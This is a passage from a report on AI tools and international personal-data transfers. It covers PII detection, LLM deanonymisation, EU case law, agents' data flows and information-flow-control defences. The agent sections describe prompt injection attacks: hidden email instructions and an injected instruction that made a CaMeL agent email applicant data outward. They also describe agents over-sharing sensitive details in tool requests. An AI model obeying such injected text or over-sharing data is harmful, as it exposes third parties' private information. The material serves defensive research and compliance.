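*REDACT* (2026), by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic documents in 25 languages. The table gives each detector's recall (the share of identifiers it found) for the most sensitive category, which includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

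| Detector | How it works | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Fixed patterns and named-entity recognition | 7% |
| GLiNER | A multilingual model that looks for the types of identifier it is given | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | An open-weight model trained to label personal data | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | A general language model with instructions | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A general language model with instructions | 77% |

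The two general models did best in all 25 languages. They were also much better at finding incomplete identifiers, such as an initial with a surname. Claude found 84% of these and Presidio 2%. But both are hosted models, so an employer that used them for redaction would first have to send out the unredacted text.

The test was stricter than redaction requires, because a detector got no credit for finding a name but giving it the wrong type, even though redaction would still hide the name. The same rule applied to other identifiers. But the test may also have been easy in one way, since synthetic documents can state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real ones do.

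Other tests also found big differences between methods. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reported recall of 60.5% for their hybrid method, 43.7% for GPT-4o and 36.2% for standard named-entity recognition. In Polish, the hybrid scored 0.60 and the standard detectors 0.26 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with how often a detector's flags are correct.

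*PRvL* (2025) reported much higher recall, with 98.2% for a detector based on the language model BERT and 96.9% for a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. It used different documents and counted an identifier as found even if the model gave it the wrong label. A recall of 98% seems achievable, but an employer shouldn't assume the same result on its own files.

Even 98% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a detector catches each identifier independently with probability 0.98, the chance that it catches all 20 in a prompt is

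0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

About one in three prompts with 20 identifiers would still contain at least one after cleaning. A long grievance file could easily have 200 identifiers, and the chance of removing them all is below 2%. To clean 95% of the 20-identifier prompts completely, the detector would need a recall of about 99.7%.

A detector that misses an unusual surname once will tend to miss it again, so real errors are not independent. If the 20 identifiers are five names that appear four times each, and the detector always catches or misses all four appearances of a name, the chance of a clean prompt rises to 0.98^5, or about 90%. But when the detector misses a name, it stays in the prompt in all four places.

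### Recognising people without their names

Even a tool that found every name would not make the file anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in July, gives the example of a street with several people in black suits and several people walking dogs. If only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, the two facts together pick out that person. Similarly, there may be only one engineer in Madrid who came back from sick leave in March and complained about a night shift.

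Language models can now quickly match pseudonymous profiles to real people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and their co-authors found that an AI agent with internet access could re-identify users of the forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles. They compare this to work that would take a human investigator hours.

Wen and Li measured how much redaction helps against such an agent. They generated fictional interviews from public information about 822 real people, removed direct identifiers and told the models to identify each speaker. They then tested several defences on 143 interviews whose speaker at least one model had already identified. Before any further redaction, the models identified the speaker correctly 75.1% of the time on average. After Presidio masked the named entities, the average fell to 62.0%, but at least one model still identified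 the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews.

Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases that contain few names to mask, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered average accuracy to 45.9%. Removing the revealing phrases, which a small open-weight model was trained to find, lowered it to 35.1%. Substituting false details worked about as well but would make a grievance file unusable.

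Telling the models to respect privacy changed their answers the most, lowering accuracy to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its web searches had already found it. Turning search off doesn't remove the risk either. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training.

These figures exaggerate the danger for most employees. The 822 people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, and the set of 143 interviews included only those that a model could solve. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, and found matches they considered verified for 43 (3.4%). The risk is higher for people whose work is public. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li identified six of the 24 interviewees who had mentioned specific research projects.

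There is probably less information online about a complainant in Madrid than about a scientist. But if the redacted file leaks, her colleagues would need far fewer details than a stranger to recognise her.

### Whether redacted text is still personal data

Replacing names with placeholders and keeping a table to restore them is pseudonymisation. The text is still personal data for the employer, because the employer has the table. It is less clear whether the text is personal data for the AI provider, which doesn't have the table.

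The leading judgment is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice delivered on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. As datenschutz notizen explains, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. It then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the former shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to another organisation.

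The court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). Interview notes in a grievance file would therefore relate to the witness as well as to the person the witness describes. The court also accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But this did not excuse the SRB from telling people that Deloitte would receive their data. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the organisation itself can identify people at that point.

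Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a provider without the table can still receive personal data. If the provider is a processor, meaning it handles data on someone else's behalf, the test is whether the controller can identify the people in the data. The Madrid employer can identify the complainants, so the redacted file is personal data for its provider too, and the rules on transfers still apply. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

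A provider that uses prompts to train its own models is acting for itself, so the EDPB would consider what that provider could find out. Under the draft, a web search counts as a possible means of identification, and a contractual promise not to identify people is not the same as a legal ban, so the provider's terms would not settle the matter. Wen and Li's results would make it hard to argue that a detailed file is anonymous just because the names have been removed.

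The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether sending a redacted prompt is a transfer of personal data. Until one does, the Madrid office should treat it as a transfer. Redaction is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm from a leak and strengthens the employer's case in a transfer impact assessment.

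### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, and regards this as writing the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into the GDPR.

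Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the proposed change to the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". He and the European Data Protection Board also objected that the law should define personal data by what it is, not by what it isn't. The Commission wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal. Both authorities opposed this because it would let the Commission decide how far the law reaches, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

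noyb argues in *Ranking* (2026) that the Commission's plan would have put even online advertising outside the GDPR. Industry groups took the other side. When a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the new definition in February 2026, D9+ business federations (2026) from 11 countries protested that this undermined one of the package's main simplifications. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion.

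The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. The current definition therefore still applies.

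The Commission's wording would probably have helped AI providers more than employers. A provider could have argued that redacted prompts were not personal data in its hands, at least when it used them for its own purposes. The employer would still have had most of its duties because it kept the table of names.

### Whether bans and training change behaviour

There is little good evidence on which measures keep personal data from leaving through AI tools. No published study appears to have compared what staff paste into these tools before and after a ban or a training course, so most of what is known comes from incidents.

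The Dutch chatbot leaks show that a written rule is not enough, since the staff involved had often broken one. The Victorian child protection case is better evidence about general privacy training than about training on AI tools, because ordinary staff there had not yet taken a course on those tools.

Incidents are also a biased sample, so bans could work fairly well and still look useless. If a ban stops a hundred people from uploading a file and one person ignores it, only that one upload could end up in a regulator's report.

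Technical blocks are easier to evaluate, though counting visits to ChatGPT from office computers can mislead. Blocking the website will reduce those visits, but some of the use may move to personal phones, where the employer can't see it. The Victorian department's reports to OVIC on its blocks would be more informative if they covered what staff did on their own devices, perhaps through an anonymous survey.

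An employer could test its measures by comparing two similar offices, one with a ban on unapproved AI tools and the other with the same ban plus an approved tool. The approved tool seems likely to make the bigger difference, because people mostly use unapproved tools to save time, and a ban alone leaves them with the same work to do.

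## How AI agents multiply transfers

Redaction, warnings and bans take effect when someone puts data into an AI tool, but an AI agent fetches much of the data itself. The user gives it a task, and the agent works out the steps, opens files and mailboxes, and calls other companies' services until the task is done. A one-sentence request can lead the agent to send other people's data to companies the user has never heard of.

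### Where data leaves during a task

An agent is a program built around a language model. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with the next step, such as a mailbox search. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

An agent first sends personal data to a new recipient when it reads something. Suppose an employer keeps its email on a server in Madrid and uses a US provider's model, and a user asks the agent for a briefing. When the agent opens an email through a connector, the text goes to the provider. The user may not know which emails the agent opened.

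The tools an AI agent uses can also receive personal data. As with a chatbot's web search, a request to a tool may contain a name or a diagnosis that the agent took from an email. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls such requests "de facto partial outputs". The agent sends them to outside services during the task, so the user and the controller may not notice them.

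Many agents also store notes in a memory for later tasks. If another company hosts the memory, that company receives the notes. The AEPD warns that an agent with one undivided memory may carry data from one activity into another and pass it to companies that had no part in the first. A note about someone's sick leave could appear weeks later in a request to a travel agency.

An agent may also hand part of the work to a second agent, possibly run by another company. The second agent needs some of the context to do its part, and it may have its own tools and memory, so it can share or store that data again where the user cannot see it.

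Some agents skip connectors and operate the user's computer directly, moving the cursor and viewing the screen. These agents can access whatever the user can. If a colleague's message pops up during the task, the agent may send it to the provider too.

### A meeting prepared from a mailbox

Suppose the manager works in Madrid and asks an agent to prepare Thursday's meeting about the grievances. Colleagues from Montreal and Mexico City will attend, and the three offices are separate companies. The agent program runs on the Madrid company's own server and calls each outside service directly. It reads 40 emails that name 31 people, only four of whom will be at the meeting. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

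| What the agent does | Recipient | Country | Times it sends data | Did the manager knowingly choose the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the emails and later results to the model | AI provider | US | 12 | Yes |
| Looks up a mediator and two witnesses | Search company | US | 5 | No |
| Gets two voice messages transcribed | Transcription company | Brazil | 2 | No |
| Saves notes about the dispute | Memory host | Singapore | 6 | No |
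| Asks another agent to find a time and a room | Second AI company | US | 1 | No |
| Emails the briefing to Montreal | Montreal company | Canada | 1 | Yes |
| Emails the briefing to Mexico City | Mexico City company | Mexico | 1 | Yes |

The agent sends personal data 28 times, to seven recipients in five countries. A contract or an adequacy decision can cover repeated sending to the same recipient, so the number of recipients is more useful to a lawyer than the number of times data is sent. Under the EU test, the Madrid company makes seven transfers and needs a ground for each. The manager chose three of the seven recipients. The true number of recipients is probably higher, because the table leaves out the cloud hosts that these companies may use.

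The legal grounds for the transfers would also differ. The employer would have to check whether each of the three US companies has joined the Data Privacy Framework. Brazil has an adequacy decision. Transfers to the memory host in Singapore would need standard contractual clauses and a transfer impact assessment, and binding corporate rules could cover transfers to the two group companies. If the manager had pasted the same emails into a chatbot with web search turned off, her employer might have needed only one ground.

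If the AI provider runs the agent on its own servers, the employer makes one transfer to the provider, which then passes data to most of the other companies as onward transfers. The data reaches the same places, but the employer has to rely on the provider to find out what those places are.

An agent does not necessarily add recipients. The AEPD notes that if an agent replaces an administrator and uses the same services, the data processing is the same. There may even be less processing, because websites may not be able to track the person behind the agent with cookies. In the Madrid example, a human assistant would also have emailed Montreal and Mexico City. But she could have listened to the voice messages herself and would have had no reason to keep her notes in Singapore.

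Testing the agent once would not show everywhere the data might go. According to the AEPD, small differences, such as a delayed reply from a service, can lead an agent to take a different path each time unless the organisation controls the agent's sources and tools. The data could therefore go to different companies when the agent handles next week's meeting.

This is an even bigger problem for the Montreal office, because Quebec requires the assessment before the information leaves the province, and an agent that chooses its own tools picks the recipient during the task. The office could comply by limiting the agent to services the office has already assessed. The AEPD also recommends lists of permitted services, though for other reasons.

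### Who is responsible for the agent's choice

Regulators in Spain and the UK have rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy relieves an organisation of responsibility. The employer can therefore still be responsible for the transfer to the transcription company, even though the manager did not choose that company and perhaps nobody at her employer did. Building the agent does not by itself make the AI provider responsible instead.

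According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means of processing data. The processing remains attributable to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines its purposes and essential means. The AEPD adds in its guide that a controller has taken part in the agent's design, if only by choosing to use one. On this view, the Madrid employer made the relevant decision when it gave the agent access to mailboxes and outside services.

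The AEPD suggests working out each recipient's role by asking what that role would be if no agent were involved. A service that only provides opening hours, and cannot link the request to anyone, has no role under data protection law. If a hospital's agent sends treatment details to an insurer, the hospital and the insurer are both controllers, as they would be if a clerk had sent the details.

By this reasoning, the transcription company is probably the employer's processor. The search company may also be a controller if it keeps queries to improve its own products. In that case, the employer has disclosed a witness's name for a purpose unrelated to the grievances.

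The AEPD expects the controller to document these flows, identify every third party and its role, and record the destination countries of any additional transfers. A controller that cannot provide the required safeguards should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another type. The AEPD also warns against shifting all the blame to a human supervisor, so an employer could not defend itself just by showing that the manager had clicked "approve".

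Agents can also create new legal relationships. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, for example to access a news service. If the manager's agent accepted a transcription company's consumer terms, her employer would probably lack a suitable contract for the transfer, just as if she had opened a free account herself.

An outsider might also influence who receives the data by hiding instructions in an email, an attack called prompt injection. As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD cites the "rule of 2", under which an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted content, reaching sensitive data and acting automatically. An agent that reads incoming mail, can open the grievance file and sends messages without approval has all three.

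In the UK, the ICO took a similar position in a January 2026 report, which holds organisations responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". The new risks it lists include the difficulty of determining who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain. In October, Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

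The ICO collected evidence on AI agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026 for its guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The document it published for this purpose is not binding, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The ICO asked 30 questions, including what developers should tell the organisations that deploy agents so that they can set out their roles. It also asked about summaries that show what an agent did and with whose data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). An employer would need much the same information to find out where its data had gone.

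The law firm Freshfields observed in March 2026 that no other European authority had published guidance on agents as detailed as Spain's. Neither the Spanish guide nor the British documents decide a real case, and no regulator appears to have ruled on a transfer to a recipient that an agent chose.

### People who write to someone with an agent

The 31 people in the manager's emails did not connect anything to an AI tool. Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed their position in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. It says that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of a person's most private data. People who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that it exists or that it may read their messages.

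The DPC had spent the preceding weeks in talks with several global technology companies, which it does not name. Several had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The DPC told them that such training is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. Several also made commitments about not training on special category data, such as health data, but talks on that and other issues continue.

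These commitments matter to a complainant whose emails are in the manager's mailbox, because she has no account with the provider and therefore no setting to switch off. But they do not reduce the number of companies that receive her emails. The DPC's statement covers only training and does not rule on transfers, though the DPC says it will keep assessing other data protection issues that agents raise. Woollacott reports that it expects more cases involving agents.

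People who write to a private mailbox have less protection than those who write to an employer. If the complainant emails her sister, who connects an agent to a personal account, the household exemption probably applies to the sister, and the AEPD's guide does not cover domestic use. The DPC's pressure on providers then matters more to the complainant than any rule for employers.

### How much agents share beyond what the task needs

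Several research groups have built benchmarks that test whether agents use more personal data than a task requires. One of them, AgentDAM, checks whether an agent uses sensitive information only when necessary, according to *GapLeak* (2026).

*ToolMinimize* (2026) examines the requests that agents send to tools, which pass data to a new recipient. Its tests found widespread over-sharing, with agents including medical details in travel, workplace and financial queries. Of the sensitive items, 69.4% were in the most sensitive categories. The amount shared barely differed between user profiles, which suggests that the over-sharing comes from how agents write requests rather than from any one person's data.

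The same paper proposes software that rewrites each request before it is sent. The rewritten requests still contained some sensitive data, but mostly data the task needed, such as passengers' names for a flight booking. The agents completed every task. A stricter tool tested for comparison let slightly less data out, but the agents using it completed only 3% of tasks. The software's developers ran this comparison themselves, and an office mailbox is messier than test tasks, so an employer may not get results this good.

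*GapLeak* tests a harder situation, in which a website is designed to extract data from the agent. The agent lacks information it needs for its task, so it looks in sources it has no permission to use. Misleading guidance on the website then leads it to submit what it found. Across six models and three agent frameworks, the missing information was the main cause of disclosure. Telling agents to use only authorised information only partly reduced disclosure, and they completed fewer tasks. A check just before the agent submitted anything removed most of the unauthorised disclosure without lowering task success further.

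A test that checks only outgoing requests can miss the largest transfer. If the model runs at a US provider, the 40 emails have left Madrid by the time the agent has read them, however little personal data its later web searches contain. *PrivacySkills* (2026) addresses this problem more directly, because it evaluates whether agents avoid opening personal data they do not need. It uses fictional people in a simulated environment, so it can compare agents' behaviour but not show how often they open unnecessary data in real offices.

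*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three reasons it is hard to limit agents to the data they need, and all of them apply to the manager's meeting. "Prepare Thursday's meeting" does not specify which emails are relevant. Once an email about sick leave is in the prompt, its contents can influence later, unrelated steps. Nobody knows at the start exactly which data the agent will need, so it is easiest to give it the whole mailbox.

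Designers can avoid some of this by having the agent request only the data it needs. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list and process everyone's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. Similarly, the manager could give her agent a folder with only the six relevant emails, but she would have to find them herself, which is part of the work she wanted the agent to do.

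## Whether agents can track where data came from and where it may go

Even if the manager picked out the six relevant emails herself, her agent would still pass their contents to several companies. Her employer must be able to say afterwards which companies received them, and ideally software would stop a wrong transfer before it happened. Both tasks require a record that links each person's data to its source and to the places it may go.

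### What a record would have to contain

Article 30 of the GDPR requires most controllers to keep records of their processing. A record must state the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the kinds of recipients, any countries outside the EEA where the data is sent and, where possible, deletion deadlines. An employer could write an entry for "AI assistant for office work" in an afternoon, because it would describe the activity in general terms without naming any complainant.

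In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man asked Austria's postal company who had received his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that a controller must name the actual recipients on request, unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A complainant in Madrid could therefore ask which companies received her doctor's letter, and "AI service providers" would not be enough of an answer. If her employer later erases the letter at her request, it must normally tell each recipient, so it has to know who they are.

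The employer also has to control its provider's sub-processors. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation to engage another processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about changes so that the controller can object. The employer therefore usually has a list of companies that might handle a prompt, but the list does not show which of them handled the prompt with the doctor's letter.

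| Entry for each person's data | Where an agent's software could find it |
|---|---|
| Source | The connector that fetched the email or file |
| Purpose | The user's request, which may be as vague as "prepare Thursday's meeting" |
| Recipients | The agent's own calls to outside services, and the providers' lists of sub-processors |
| Countries | Contracts and region settings; sometimes a field in the provider's reply |
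| Legal ground | A decision by the employer or its lawyers |
| Retention and deletion | Contracts and the employer's rules; each recipient has to confirm deletion |

Software can fill in the source and direct recipients automatically. The other entries depend largely on contracts and people's decisions, so a person has to supply them before the agent starts.

### Logs and lineage

The simplest record is an activity log, which lists each step with its time, the tool the agent called and what it sent. An agent program can write one easily because every call passes through it. *APPA* (2026), a design for agent security, uses an append-only log, in which later steps can add entries but not change old ones. An employer could use such a log to identify the seven recipients in the earlier example, but only after the data had been sent. Like software that inspects prompts, the log also creates a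 new store of sensitive data.

A log may show that a briefing went to Montreal without showing whose data it contained. Lineage metadata fills this gap by recording what each item came from. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes lineage using entities (such as a file or a summary), activities (such as summarising) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Standard relations connect them. For example, "wasDerivedFrom" links the briefing to each of the three grievance files.

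To answer the complainant's question, software can follow these links from the doctor's letter to every summary, note and request that the agent made from it. If agents pass work to one another, each handoff needs its own entry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes these handoffs in "decision–action lineage", a chain from the source data to the effects of an action. Lineage in this sense is a vocabulary for designers and PROV is a way to describe what happened, so neither can be used to determine whether a transfer is lawful.

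In August 2026, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, updated a tool for exploring which open models developers have derived from which others. The tool does not trace the data in people's prompts.

### How labels restrict destinations

Information flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can leave the system. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and several research groups have recently applied it to AI agents. The basic rule is that an output carries all the labels of its inputs and may go to a destination only if every label permits it.

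*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both, because a reader must have permission to read each source.

The same rule works with countries. Suppose lawyers at the three offices have approved the destinations below. The lists are invented and do not describe what the law allows.

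| Source | Permitted countries |
|---|---|
| Madrid grievances | Spain, Ireland, Canada, United States |
| Montreal grievances | Canada, Ireland, United States |
| Mexico City grievances | Mexico, Canada, United States |
| Madrid and Montreal combined | Ireland, Canada, United States |
| All three combined | Canada, United States |

Under these lists, the agent may therefore send all three files to a model in the United States and email the summary to Montreal. It may not email the summary to Madrid or Mexico City, even though both offices supplied part of it. Madrid, for example, would receive Montreal's grievances, which nobody has approved for Spain.

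Now suppose the doctor's letter also has a label, which permits only Spain and Ireland. If the summary includes the letter, no country is permitted by all four labels, so the agent cannot send it anywhere. The agent also may not send the letter to the US model to produce the summary.

Adding a source can shrink the permitted set or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. If each label independently permitted a given country with probability 0.8, the chance that ten labels all permitted it would be

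0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

Real labels are not independent. If 40 emails from one office all have the same label, those after the first add no restriction, so the number of different labels matters more than the number of documents.

A label that listed only countries would also be too crude for real use. The EU test depends on which organisation receives the data, and Quebec's rule applies even if the data only goes to Toronto. A usable label would have to name the approved recipients and where each may process the data.

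### Removing a label safely

The safest way to remove a restriction is to leave out the source that caused it and generate the summary again. Deleting the sentence about the doctor's letter from a finished summary is less reliable, because the letter may have influenced other sentences. Costa and colleagues describe related work on finding the messages that influenced a model's answer and having the model answer again using only those, so that the new answer can carry fewer labels.

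Another method limits how much an answer can contain. An isolated model reads the restricted text and replies only "yes" or "no", and a policy may then place fewer restrictions on the reply than on the text. This works well against hidden instructions, since an attacker can't fit much into one word. It protects privacy much less well, because the answer to a question such as "Is María López off sick with depression?" may be the most sensitive fact in the file.

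Organisations sometimes have a good reason to release restricted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a policy must authorise any such release and that software must still enforce the policy while the agent runs. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the labels change when the person who owns the data authorises its disclosure to a particular destination. This approach would suit South Korea's consent rules better than the EU's, because an employee's consent may not count as freely given under EU rules.

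Adding Mexico to the Madrid file's label would usually require new legal grounds, such as signed contractual clauses with the Mexican company. The record should show who approved the change and why. A model should not remove a label just because a summary looks anonymous, since people can often be recognised without their names.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The best-known systems of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES, protect agents against prompt injection. Both use two language models. One plans the task and can call tools. The other reads untrusted text, such as incoming email, but has no access to tools, so instructions hidden in the text cannot make it misuse them.

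*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program before it has seen any emails. An interpreter runs the program, passes the emails to a second model, and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check a policy, such as one that forbids sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

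FIDES, a Microsoft system, hides restricted text from the planning model by storing it in variables, named containers that the model can pass to tools without reading. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference from CaMeL is that a FIDES agent may open a variable if it needs to, whereas CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A FIDES agent that opens a variable takes on the variable's label, which can rule out later actions.

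Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated user tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Environment | Unprotected agent | FIDES, policy checks off | FIDES, policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
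| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

FIDES's checks stopped every prompt injection that would have broken the policies, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. The agent completed fewer tasks with FIDES, but much of that drop appeared even with the checks off, because GPT-4o struggled to work with text it could not see. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, though both models are now old.

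CaMeL has a similar drawback. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialist agents. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests included no rules on who may receive data, so adding rules about countries could lower task success further.

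The same study found that labels can disappear when agents delegate work. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for data about job applicants and told a third to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated the whole message as trusted. An attacker's instruction hidden in the applicant data then made the third agent email the data to an outside address. A modified version, multi-CaMeL, passes data separately from instructions and keeps the record of where the data came from. It stopped all the attacks in a larger benchmark but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

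### Systems from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a system based on FIDES that asks a person to approve actions that would break a policy. It reduces the number of approvals by telling the agent about the labels and policies, so that the agent can plan around them. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

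Labels also must remain after a task ends, because the manager may ask for another summary next week. *SPA* (2026) applies information flow control to agents that continue from one request to the next. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) keeps labels on files and controls an agent's use of the command line, where one short command can open hundreds of files and contact several servers. It tracks which files a command opens, combines their labels, and checks each network request before allowing it. If the command saves a file, the file keeps the combined label, even after the computer restarts.

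Kim and colleagues ran 17 office-style tasks three times each. An agent with Flowsh completed 88.2% of the runs, compared with 96.1% for an almost unrestricted agent. The completed Flowsh runs took about 25% longer and used 55% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. When nobody was available to approve exceptions, completion fell to 58.8%.

The agent did worse than average on tasks like the manager's, which combine confidential files with unchecked incoming mail. It completed only 6 of 27 such runs when no one could approve exceptions. It completed 21 with approvals, but the experiment assumed that the approver never made a mistake. Real users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Anthropic's coding tool, according to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, and they pay less attention as the number of requests grows.

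These results do not show how well the systems would control cross-border transfers. The policies that Flowsh and Prudentia use allow an agent to send confidential data anywhere if it has read only trusted material, on the assumption that the user intended it. This exception makes sense as a defence against attackers, but inadvertent transfers can happen without one, and the manager's own grievance files would count as trusted. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove the exception, but users would then have to approve more actions or the agent would complete fewer tasks. The published results therefore probably understate these effects for an employer that wants to control transfers.

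### Architectures that take account of jurisdiction

A few proposals deal with jurisdiction directly. *Cross-Border Data Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Handapangoda, 2026) describes an architecture that classifies data by its origin, destination and applicable law, then routes it accordingly. The architecture also keeps encryption keys within the relevant jurisdiction and produces cryptographic evidence of compliance.

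Handapangoda tested the system only in a simulation of the United States, the EU and China. The paper reports that it added 15% to 18% computing overhead. It also reports no violations in 500 simulated transfers, but says elsewhere that the system blocked 97.8% of non-compliant transfers, which would mean that some got through. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. Even a perfect score would show only that the software followed the simulation's rules, not that those rules stated the GDPR or Chinese law correctly.

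Other designs remain proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry of AI agents and data assets. Each data asset would carry its licence, consent and transfer terms, and software would check those terms whenever someone used the data, even after the data had left its source. This would be very useful for onward transfers, but it would work only if recipients joined the registry and ran the checks. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes a reference architecture for finance that translates common control objectives into the terms of each jurisdiction's laws. It is a plan for organising controls, with no running system to test.

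*Beyond Training* (2026) rates one measure, restricting inference to chosen jurisdictions, as "currently deployable" because Amazon, OpenAI and Google already sell controls for it. These controls are the regional settings described earlier, which fix where a model runs for everyone who uses the account, regardless of whose data is in a prompt.

An agent that chose which legal rules to follow would need to know which jurisdiction's law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests using real-time location, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements, along with a regularly updated database of local law. If a manager in Montreal used an agent to work on grievances from Madrid, location alone would point to Quebec's law, but the GDPR could still apply to the grievances.

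### Whether models apply the rules correctly

Instead of relying on lawyers' lists, an employer could ask a language model whether each transfer is lawful. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this task in *Safety Compliance*. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 write 1,012 short cases from the text of the GDPR, half describing permitted conduct and half describing prohibited conduct. They then used half of the cases as a test, on which guessing would score about 50%.

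Six general-purpose models scored 64% to 66% overall and 74% to 83% on the GDPR's chapter on transfers. A small model that Hu and colleagues trained on similar cases scored 77% overall and 90% on transfers. The percentages imply that there were only 42 transfer cases, so the best general-purpose model got four more of them right than the worst.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 64%, even though it had written the cases. Either judging a case is much harder than writing one to a specification, or some of the "correct" answers are wrong. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the cases highly for realism and for how well they matched the law, but their ratings are a weaker check than having lawyers decide the cases independently. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better.

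A high score would still leave a practical problem, because an agent makes many decisions in one task. If it judged each of the seven transfers in the manager's meeting correctly with probability 0.9, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right with probability

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

The test cases also supply the facts, whereas a real agent may not know whether a transcription company keeps recordings for its own purposes or where its sub-processors are. Better legal reasoning cannot provide that information. For now, it makes more sense for lawyers to approve recipients in advance and for ordinary software to check whether a recipient is approved. A model could help by flagging transfers the lawyers had not considered.

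### Where tracking fails

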